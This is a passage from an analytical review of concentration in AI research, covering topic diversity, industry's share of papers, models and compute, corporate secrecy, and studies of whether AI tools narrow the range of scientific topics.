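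State space models are a better example of a real alternative. Unlike a standard Transformer, they process long texts without comparing every word with every other. The number of papers with this keyword rose from 11 to 42 in a year, and the keyword appeared at four of the five conferences, but it accounted for only 0.2% of papers in 2025. Few people are working on the idea, but it has survived, which is what matters for Weitzman's measure of diversity.

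### Topics that lost papers

Koch and Peterson found that older approaches kept roughly the same number of papers while deep learning grew. This may no longer be true everywhere. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared papers on language, vision and machine learning from 2022–2024 with those from 2019–2021. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, and they lost papers as well as share. They included classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness and learning from graphs.

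Training methods for deep networks were also among the five, so the declining topics weren't all rivals of deep learning. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in vision, and the topic of large language models grew 2.39-fold. That is much slower than the growth at the five conferences, perhaps because a topic can include earlier work on language models that used other names. A sudden jump in a keyword's use may partly reflect researchers adopting a new label.

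*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and finds a similar turnover. Work on safety, AI agents and reasoning across text and images grew, while machine translation and graph-based methods levelled off. Turnover doesn't necessarily reduce diversity, because a field can replace half its topics and still spread its work as evenly as before.

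Lu and colleagues argue that variety is worth protecting because nobody can tell which topics will matter next. Khanbayov and Kurban provide a partial test. They wrote a rule to spot topics about to take off, based on each topic's age, growth rate, size and the number of conferences it had reached. Using data up to 2022, the rule flagged 71 of 223 topics, and 19 of those at least tripled by 2025. That 27% success rate is twice what random choice would give, but a funder who backed only the flagged topics would have missed 11 of the 30 that took off.

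### A map of 150 topics

The best evidence on how evenly AI research is spread across topics comes from *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026). They fitted a topic model to 494,311 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 in 41 conferences and 139 journals. The model lets a topic's popularity vary by year and between journals and conferences, which matters because journals published relatively more on fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences published more on robotics and deep learning.

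The analysis used 150 topics, a compromise between having topics whose words belong together and having topics that don't overlap. Over the three decades, 45 topics became more popular, 71 stayed roughly stable and 34 declined. The Gini coefficient of topic shares fell for two decades, until about 2012, as work on AI spread more evenly across topics. It then began to rise, at about the time deep learning took off.

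Zhou and colleagues suggest that deep learning overshadowed other topics, and describe their result as consistent with Klinger and colleagues' finding that AI research had narrowed. But the dates don't match, because most of Klinger and colleagues' measures kept rising until 2017.

The choice of papers may explain the difference. Klinger and colleagues' results could partly reflect changes in who posted to arXiv. Zhou and colleagues' list of journals and conferences is less exposed to this problem, but it leaves out AI papers published elsewhere, including applications in medicine and physics, where deep learning was spreading.

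The map also shows that some of the field's variety comes from differences between countries. The United States specialised in many topics, particularly language and robotics, while China concentrated on vision and classical statistical methods, and Japan on robotics and manufacturing. Countries tended to acquire new specialities close to those they already had. Papers that fitted a country's existing strengths were also more likely to be among the most cited, which gives researchers a reason to stay near those strengths. This path dependence could preserve variety worldwide, even if it limits variety within each country.

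### Conferences that grew more alike

The major conferences have become more similar. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, compared ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, with the older ICML and NeurIPS. For each year, they measured how much the frequency of each ICLR keyword differed between ICLR and the other two. The gap shrank between 2013 and 2022, and the keywords most characteristic of ICLR became more common at the older conferences. Bao and Lu also led the study of 7.18 million papers, so the two results aren't from independent teams.

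Some of the early gap may be noise, because ICLR had few papers then and keyword frequencies in a small sample vary a lot by chance. *Extracting Information About Publication Venues Using Citation-Informed Transformers* (2025) finds that papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, have steadily become more similar to those at language conferences.

Because the conferences have become more similar, an author whose work doesn't suit one is less likely to find another that accepts different kinds of work. But as with the four imaginary laboratories, this similarity doesn't show that any of the conferences became narrower.

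Bao and colleagues also tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS before deep learning took over. They scored how similar each person's new papers were to their old ones, from 0 to 100. After 2012, researchers who stayed closer to their old subjects tended to publish more but be cited less. A score 10 points higher went with about 0.3 more papers that year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentiles lower. This helps explain why researchers move to a new approach gradually rather than all at once.

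### A simulation of reciprocal reviewing

Conferences have struggled to find enough reviewers for the growing number of papers. Many now use reciprocal reviewing, in which people who submit papers must also review other people's. Lu and colleagues argue that this rule could narrow what conferences accept, because the people who submit most would do the most reviewing.

They built a simulation with 100 scientists, whose interests are points on a two-dimensional map. Five prolific scientists with similar interests submit an average of 20 papers per round, and the other 95 submit an average of 2. Each paper gets three reviewers, and scientists with nearby interests are more likely to be chosen. A scientist's availability to review is

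$$w = 1 + \rho k$$

where $k$ is the number of papers that scientist submitted and $\rho$ is the strength of reciprocity. Reviewers give lower scores to papers far from their own tastes. The conference accepts the top quarter, and authors' interests then shift towards the papers they have written, especially the accepted ones. The researchers ran 120 rounds with $\rho$ set to 0, 3 and 15, and repeated each setting 25 times. Stronger reciprocity made accepted papers cluster more tightly around the prolific group's tastes, and the scientists' interests became less varied.

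A rough calculation shows that the effect comes from prolific scientists doing more of the reviewing. Without reciprocity, the five of them have 5% of the reviewing capacity, before any matching by topic. When $\rho$ is 3, each has a weight of about 61, compared with 7 for each other scientist, which raises the group's share to 31%. When $\rho$ is 15, the share is 34%, and it can't go much higher because the group submits about 34% of the papers. Most of the increase therefore happens with moderate reciprocity.

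The result depends heavily on how reviewers behave. The scoring formula uses distance from the author's own expertise to represent quality, and gives distance from the reviewer's taste 7.5 times as much weight. If reviewers cared mainly about quality, who they were would matter much less. The prolific group also starts at the centre of the map, where the other scientists' interests are centred. Starting it near an edge would better test whether it pulls the field towards itself.

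The comparison with no reciprocity also favors the old system, because it treats all 100 scientists as equally available to review. In practice, as Bao and colleagues note, established experts typically fill conference committees. A rule that brings in ordinary authors could make the reviewer pool more varied. ICML adopted such a rule for 2026 and ICLR for 2027. Li and colleagues see these rules as a potentially sustainable response to growth, since most of the extra papers come from extra authors who could also review.

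Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, not a forecast. They had no good way to measure the policy's effect at real conferences, because it took effect during the surge in work on language models, which would have changed the accepted topics anyway.

### Whether the narrowing began in 2017

The studies agree that concentration has increased in some respect, but they date the change differently.

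| Study | Papers | Change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AI journals and conferences, 1990–2021 | Work spreads less evenly over topics | From about 2012 |
| Bao and colleagues | Three machine learning conferences, 2013–2022 | Conferences become more alike | From 2013 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science preprints, 2015–2025 | Papers become more alike | Steadily from 2015 |
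| Klinger and colleagues | AI preprints up to 2020 | Topic diversity stops rising | From 2017 |
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science papers, 1990–2025 | Attention becomes less even | From 2017 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five AI conferences, 2017–2025 | Language models surge | After 2022 |

Two of the six studies report different changes in 2017. Klinger and colleagues found that AI stopped becoming more varied, whereas Lu and colleagues found that computer science became more concentrated. Computer science could have become more concentrated because AI's share of it was growing, even if AI itself had kept becoming more varied.

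The Transformer also seems unlikely to have caused either change so quickly. The paper introducing it came out in mid-2017, and other researchers needed time to read it, run experiments and publish. Lu and colleagues draw their curves with a three-year rolling average, which can shift the apparent start of a rise by a year or so. A delayed response to AlexNet would fit the same curve, as would the steady growth of deep learning.

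Language models came to dominate the five conferences only after 2022. In that year, five years after the Transformer appeared, fewer than 4% of the conferences' papers had a language model keyword. Many more probably used Transformers without having such a keyword, since the design had already spread to vision. The strongest evidence of concentration on language models therefore comes from 2023 onwards. The topic models in Klinger et al. and Zhou et al. don't cover those years. None of the six studies has measured diversity up to 2025 using only AI papers and the same number of papers from each year.

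## How much of the field a few companies account for

Research can be concentrated in a few organisations as well as on a few topics. A handful of companies could dominate AI by writing most of the papers, attracting most of the citations, building most of the large models, or having most of the computing power, data and skilled people. These don't always go together. Companies wrote about one in nine AI papers in 2024, but built nine out of ten of the notable AI models released in 2025.

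### Who gained when deep learning took off

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, estimated how the rise of deep learning changed who publishes at leading conferences. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

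They treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock, because few people had expected it. To measure its effect, they needed to know how many papers each group of organisations would have published at AI conferences if it had never happened. They estimated this with a generalised synthetic control, which uses the non-AI conferences to predict the AI ones. For conference $i$ in year $t$, the predicted number of papers is

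$$\hat{Y}_{it} = \beta x_{it} + \lambda_i f_t + \alpha_i + \eta_t$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the total number of papers at conference $i$ in year $t$, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each conference, and $\eta_t$ is a constant for each year. The trends that many conferences share are $f_t$, and $\lambda_i$ is how closely conference $i$ followed them before 2012. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number, averaged over the AI conferences from 2012 onwards.

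| Group | Papers with any author from the group | Credit shared among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

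The figures are papers per conference per year. The gap for technology companies rose steeply, reaching about 180 papers per conference by 2019, but the average doesn't show this rise. The ten biggest companies accounted for much of the gain. When Ahmed and Wahed left them out, the gain for all companies together fell from 47 papers to 20.

The first column counts a paper once for every group with an author on it, while the second splits one credit among the paper's authors. Universities ranked 51 to 200 held steady by the first count but fell by the second, probably because they increasingly appeared as partners on other groups' papers. Joint work also explains most of the companies' gain. Papers written jointly by companies and universities rose by 41 per conference per year, compared with 8 for papers by companies alone. Of the 41 additional joint papers, 26 involved a top-50 university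 and only 4 involved one ranked 301 to 500.

The model controls for the size of the conference, so −14.3 means about 14 fewer papers than expected at a conference that big. AI conferences were growing fast, so these universities may have published more papers than before even as their share shrank.

Ahmed and Wahed blame unequal access to computing power, which they call the "compute divide". Two checks support 2012 as the turning point. They found no effect at software engineering conferences, and none when they tested 2009 as the turning point instead. But AlexNet also showed companies that AI could make money, so companies would probably have hired researchers and published more even if every university could have afforded the same chips.

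### Company papers and citations since 2020

In a 2023 *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces the article.

That was close to the peak. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that the share of papers acknowledging company funding also fell, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

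A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer papers, since the five conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

Companies account for much less of the research outside the leading conferences. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, puts industry at 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and academia at 68.1%. Industry's share is lower here than the 38% at leading conferences partly because the Index covers journals and minor conferences, where companies rarely publish. The conference figure also counts any paper with at least one industry author, whereas the Index's shares add up to 100%.

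It is too early to conclude that company papers have lost the citation advantage they had up to 2020. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, industry had 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. However, Google alone had 7 in 2024, more than industry as a whole, because the Index puts joint papers with universities in a separate category. Much of the drop could therefore come from companies publishing with academics instead of alone. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

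### Who builds the large models

Companies' dominance is clearest in large models. In the *Science* article, the three-year average of industry's share of the ten biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, also held the best score 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on.

The latest figures come from a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for their performance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI counts 95 such models in 2025, of which companies built 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities built five together, and universities built one alone. The earlier figure of 96% covers only the ten biggest models, so the difference between the two figures isn't a trend.

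OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so the top three account for 44%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the 20 organisations the chapter lists is roughly 0.1, about what it would be if ten developers had each released the same number of models. By this count, companies have almost entirely displaced universities, but no single company dominates. The count gives small and huge models equal weight, though, so it probably understates the lead of the richest developers.

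### Computing power, data and people

How concentrated computing power is depends on whether one counts owners or users. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies rent much of it out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

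Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by power, at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough because both companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

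OpenAI and Anthropic are using a growing share of the world's AI computing power. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, which is not a forecast, the two companies start with 20% between them and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would then have about 80% within five years. These figures include computing power used to answer customers' questions, so they measure the size of the businesses better than the size of their research programmes.

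Nobody has comparable figures for data. Companies gather data from their users on a scale no university can match (WhatsApp users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they train their leading models on.

The evidence on where new AI PhDs work is mixed. The *Science* article reported that the share of new AI PhDs in North America going to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, describes a "notable reversal": the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia.

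Universities may still be losing their most influential researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, which found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. This compares two extreme groups, so it shows whom companies recruit but not how many people leave.

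### Newcomers and Chinese laboratories

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that some newcomers had caught up with established companies in building large models, which they couldn't have done if a few companies controlled everything needed. The paper compared companies by the number of calculations in their largest publicly known training run. Google's laboratories led for much of the 2010s, but by 2023 OpenAI, founded in 2015, held the record with GPT-4, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. Google's PaLM 2 used about $7 \times 10^{24}$. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was close behind with $4 \times 10^{24}$ for Claude 2.

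Newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have joined the leading group, but they weren't ordinary start-ups. OpenAI had Microsoft as a partner from 2019, and many of Anthropic's first employees came from OpenAI. Their success is therefore poor evidence that a university or a small company could do the same.

Chinese companies are a stronger counterexample, because they have their own investors and researchers. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that companies such as Tencent and Baidu trailed their American rivals in citations per author. But by 2025 China was producing 30 notable models a year and the United States 50, and as of March 2026 the best Chinese model was 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, according to Quartz's report on the AI Index.

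Chinese laboratories now also make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that open-weight models had been closing the gap with proprietary ones. Access to open-weight models reduces the leading companies' control over other people's research, since a university that can't afford to train a large model can still study the inner workings of one. It could also draw academics further towards language models, because these are now free to use.

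### Whether rivals with one design count as diversity

Competing companies can still do much the same research. Cottier and colleagues took the ten largest language models with public documentation and recorded which earlier inventions each one used. The most widely adopted came from Google, including the Transformer and LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. Developers used OpenAI's inventions about a third as often as Google's. Newer developers caught up with Google largely by building on its design.

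Rao-Stirling diversity accounts for both the number of rivals and how similar they are. Suppose ten equal companies all train Transformers with small variations, so that every pair is a distance of 0.1 apart. Their diversity is 0.045. For two equal companies with very different methods, 0.8 apart, it is 0.2, more than four times as high. Entropy ignores distance, so it would be much higher for the ten companies than for the two.

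The small variations do have some value. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, developed a more efficient form of the Transformer's attention mechanism and published the details. When several companies decide separately, one may pursue a variation that the others rejected. Companies can also have different priorities, such as selling access to their models or giving them away.

But their decisions aren't fully independent, because the companies hire from the same group of people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced a move from DeepMind to Anthropic two days later. According to figures in Fortune (2026), 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.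 Such moves spread good ideas quickly, but they make it harder for any company to keep its research different from the others'.

The companies share hardware too. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If Hooker is right that hardware determines which methods succeed, sharing it will push all of these companies toward the same methods.

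Having several rival companies protects well against one company's bad judgement or bankruptcy, but only weakly against a flaw in the Transformer, which would affect them all at once. The argument for continuing research on alternatives to deep learning is about that shared risk.

### Whether leading laboratories publish less

Some laboratories have become more secretive. According to Fortune, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its work.

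DeepMind still publishes on a large scale. *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026), a blog essay, counts more than 175 DeepMind papers at NeurIPS in 2025. This figure is compatible with the embargo, because a company can publish many papers and still hold back the few that matter most to its competitors.

There is better evidence that companies now disclose less about their models. Stanford HAI found that developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had private code. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40.

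Yet Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, conference papers with industry authors have documented their experiments more thoroughly than purely academic papers, for instance by sharing code and describing the hardware. They suggest this is compatible with companies publishing a smaller share of the papers. The work companies still publish may be essentially academic, done by people with academic habits, and its code may no longer give the company an advantage. If so, the published papers are more open partly because companies are keeping more of their other work private.

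The evidence suggests that leading companies now withhold more of their most valuable work. It doesn't show that they publish fewer papers. A count of papers per researcher at each laboratory would be a more direct test, but none of these studies includes one.

### How unpublished research distorts the measures

Every study of topics or citations in this field relies on public documents. These leave out companies' private research, which makes companies' share of the work look too small. How the omission affects measured diversity depends on what the companies keep private.

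Suppose AI researchers run 1,500 projects, with 900 on language models and 200 on each of three other topics. If each project produces one paper, 60% of the papers are about language models and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.41. Now suppose companies stop publishing 500 of the language model projects. Language models drop to 40% of the papers and the index falls to 0.28. The field appears to have become more varied, although nobody has changed what they work on.

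Secrecy can also make the field look narrower than it is. If companies publish all their work on language models but hide 400 of the projects on other topics, the share of published papers about language models rises to 82%.

The DeepMind embargo covers generative AI, which suggests that published papers understate the concentration on language models. They may also understate how much it has increased, since secrecy seems to have grown. But a company that found a better design than the Transformer would also have a very strong reason to keep it secret. One secret project of this kind would hardly affect entropy, but it could add a lot to Weitzman diversity, which depends on whether an alternative exists, not on how many people work on it.

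Companies also choose what to publish within a topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI by five leading companies and six American universities. It found that the companies' work increasingly concentrates on what happens before a product's release, such as testing a model and aligning it with its developers' intentions. The published papers can't show whether companies have lost interest in problems that appear after release or study them privately because the results would embarrass them.

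Citation counts have a similar weakness. A company that stops publishing will seem to lose influence even if others copy its products, because researchers have no new papers to cite. Databases also miss some of what companies release. Cottier and colleagues found so few OpenAI publications in OpenAlex that they had to add 82 by hand. The AI Index also takes its publication and citation figures from OpenAlex.

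Private research can also hide duplication. If three companies secretly solve the same problem and one later publishes the solution, the literature gains one paper for three projects, and research effort is more concentrated than the published papers. The human baseline comes from published papers, so it misses this duplication. An automated researcher may look narrow compared with that baseline and still be no narrower than the people inside the leading companies.

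## How AI tools have affected the range of human research

Published papers leave out research that companies keep private, but they can show how research changes when people start using AI. If researchers who use AI tools already cluster on fewer subjects, automated researchers might do the same. This evidence is indirect, because most of it comes from sciences other than AI and because people still chose the questions, while AI helped them analyse data or write up results. An automated researcher would choose the questions as well as do the analysis and writing.

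### What scientists gain from using AI

In the best-known study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to study what happens when other scientists adopt those methods.

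The researchers trained a language model called BERT to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875 out of a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged.

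The model misses AI use that authors don't mention in the title or abstract, and there may be a lot of it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found AI methods in 7.6% of about 348,000 *PLOS ONE* articles when it used the methods sections, but in only 2.1% when it used the abstracts. AI papers that the model misses are counted in the comparison group, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

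Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But some of this gap reflects who adopts AI. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user. If a random 0.75% of papers used AI, a scientist with one paper would have a 0.75% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 50 papers a 31% chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be overrepresented among AI users even if AI didn't help them.

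In supplementary notes to the accepted manuscript, the researchers compared scientists who adopted AI in their third year with others who had similar early records and never adopted it. By their tenth year, the adopters had 24% more citations a year and published about 10% more papers. These gains are still a reason to adopt AI, but a much weaker one than a threefold difference in output would be.

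### How Hao and colleagues measured narrowing

They used an embedding model, which turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so one can treat the numbers as positions and measure the distance between papers. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the average position $\mathbf{c}$ of each group, and calculated what they call its knowledge extent:

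$$\mathrm{KE} = \max_i \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position of paper $i$, so the knowledge extent is the distance from the centre of the group to its farthest paper. The measurement was repeated 1,000 times for each field. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and their knowledge extent was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

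The paper's abstract describes this as a 4.63% shrinkage in the volume of topics studied. But the figure is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean that about one topic in twenty has disappeared.

A single remote paper can determine a batch's knowledge extent, so 999 papers on one subject and one paper far away could score as high as a batch spread over many subjects. Hao and colleagues also found lower entropy among AI papers, so the result doesn't rest on outliers alone. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a measure that is less sensitive to outliers, the average distance from the centre, for 39 million papers in medicine and social science.

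Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different approach, using a language model to classify the research methods in 227 million works of all kinds. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among those that didn't.

Both results compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, so neither shows that science as a whole, which includes both kinds, has narrowed. Suppose a field's papers are spread evenly over four topics. If 0.75% of its papers then use AI and are all on one topic, while the rest stay evenly spread, that topic's share rises from 25% to only 25.6%. The effect would be much larger if most scientists adopted AI and their topics shifted in the same way.

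### Whether AI draws people to subjects with plenty of data

Hao and colleagues think AI draws work towards subjects that already have a lot of data. *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026), a *Science* news report, describes the feedback loop they propose. Popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI tools useful, and the resulting advances attract more people to the same problems. This resembles the "monoculture of knowing" that Messeri and Crockett warned about.

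To test the idea, the researchers counted how often papers on each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset". Topics with more of these words also had a larger share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the years up to 2014, 0.36 in the deep learning years that followed and 0.43 from 2023. The last figure means differences in data account for about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics. Funding, earlier citations and earlier novelty had almost no correlation with AI use.

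They then sorted topics into ten tiers by how much data each seemed to have, and did the same for the other factors. In every tier, AI papers covered less ground than other papers. The result is therefore less likely to come only from AI being common in certain topics. But the amount of data in a topic also can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remains among topics with similar amounts.

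Selection could still explain much of the gap. AI suits some problems better than others, such as classifying medical images, and scientists may have been working on those problems anyway. Papers chosen for a shared method will also tend to look narrower than the rest, which use hundreds of methods. Papers that use telescopes, for example, presumably cover fewer topics than papers that don't, but that wouldn't show that telescopes had narrowed science. AI papers also share words such as "neural network" and "accuracy" in their abstracts, which may place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

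A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they adopted AI and check whether their research topics moved closer to other people's. The matched comparison tested citations and output this way, but not breadth. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the patterns they found.

They also report that papers citing the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which people gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. But the papers that cite an AI paper also cover a 3.46% wider range of topics. Both findings would make sense if many AI papers supply a method that people use in unrelated subjects. For example, a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same neural network have little reason to cite each other.

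### Unusual combinations on familiar subjects

Other evidence suggests that AI makes individual papers more unusual. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top 10% for new combinations of existing knowledge, and 5 points more likely to introduce new terms.

Individual papers can become more novel while the papers as a group become narrower. If ten teams all apply a new kind of neural network to images of skin cancer, each may combine ideas that nobody has combined before, though all ten work on the same problem. The new idea in such combinations may often be AI itself. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of works using AI cited computer science, compared with less than 30% of other works. In most fields, works using AI were no more likely than other works to cite other outside disciplines.

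Language models may also broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and five co-authors (2026) studied papers that included 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who drafted with language models cited more varied earlier work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. Their output also rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. More varied references could mean that scientists are drawing on more ideas, or that language models make it easier to fill out a bibliography.

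### Distances between papers before and after ChatGPT

If language models were narrowing science, papers should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues looked for this change in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

They listed the scientific terms in each paper and calculated each term's share of all the term mentions in that paper. They then drw 100,000 random pairs of papers from each discipline and year, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the papers in each pair. This distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average was close to 1 in every discipline and year, because two random papers rarely share many terms.

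In physics and mathematics, the average distance barely changed over the decade. In the health and life sciences, it fell, much more steeply after 2022. From these figures alone, one could conclude that language models were making biomedical research less diverse.

But many of the terms the papers shared had nothing to do with the subject. Journals had been standardising their articles, so more papers included the same statements about licences, competing interests and each author's contribution. When the researchers removed 105 of these stock phrases, such as "creative commons" and "informed consent", most of the decline disappeared.

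### How boilerplate passes for lost diversity

Suppose two medical papers each mention 97 scientific terms once, and have none in common. One is about asthma and the other about hip replacements. The distance between them is 1. The journals then require both papers to print the same three stock phrases, so 3% of the terms in each paper are now shared. When the shared terms have the same frequency in both papers, the distance is

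$$\sqrt{1 - 0.03} \approx 0.985$$

The distance has fallen by 0.015, although neither paper has changed its subject. The fall in computer science over the whole decade was only slightly larger, at 0.016. When a measure starts so close to its maximum, a small change in format can look like a large change in subject.

The correction also has a weakness, because the 105 phrases it removes include "data sets", "data processing" and "statistical analysis", which are common in formal statements but also describe real research. If AI were drawing biomedical work towards subjects with plenty of data, papers would probably share more of these phrases, and removing them would hide part of the effect. Bekkerman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the phrases may also appear in research text.

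A small decline remains in the health sciences. In one test, the data favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one, but that evidence disappeared when the researchers left out 2025. The result for the life sciences was inconclusive. Three years of data after 2022 are too few to rule out a slow effect.

Licence statements are unlikely to explain the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because the study used data from titles and abstracts. But the standard vocabulary of AI methods could cause a milder version of the same problem.

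### Close matches that an average misses

The average distance between random papers can also hide repetition. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers on very different subjects one year and 500 pairs of near-duplicates the next. Only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs in the second year would be near-duplicates, so the average distance would fall by about 0.1%, even though half of the papers would add almost nothing.

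Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, instead looked for close matches between passages from more than 26,000 papers in eight fields and passages from work published in the previous five years. They filtered out licensing and funding statements, and always compared 300 papers with 3,000 earlier ones so that growth in the literature couldn't by itself create more matches.

The share of text that closely resembled earlier work stayed at about 0.43% from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 1.34% by 2025. By then, a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage. The later paper cited the earlier one in only about 5% of matching pairs. An AI classifier also classified 139 pairs of passages in 2025 as expressing essentially the same scientific idea, compared with about 26 a year before 2021.

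This is better evidence of growing repetition than a change in average distance, but almost 99% of the text still had no match. The best-fitting start of the rise was 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models can't be the only cause. They may have sped it up by spreading conventional phrasing. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) similarly finds that papers written with language models have titles and abstracts closer to the centre of their topics. The ideas in these papers may be less original, or the language describing them may be more standard.

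### Why the two large studies can both be right

Hao and colleagues described a conflict between individual and collective benefits. Bekkerman and colleagues studied a different question, though they present their results as a challenge to that account.

| | Hao and colleagues | Bekkerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1980–2025 | 2015–2025 |
| Kind of AI | Mostly machine learning and deep learning, as research methods | Language models, however people used them |
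| Comparison | AI papers with other papers | All papers before and after 2022 |
| Text | Titles and abstracts | Full papers |
| Measure | Distance from the centre to the farthest paper | Average distance between random papers |

The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found would barely show up in the other study. If 0.75% of papers use AI, the chance that two random papers both do is about 1 in 18,000. A sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about six such pairs, so the average would hardly change even if all the AI papers were on one subject.

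The timing is also compatible, since scientists were using machine learning long before 2022 and any narrowing it caused would already be part of the earlier trend. Hao and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with 4.8 million papers from 2023 onwards and got similar results, but they consider this evidence preliminary.

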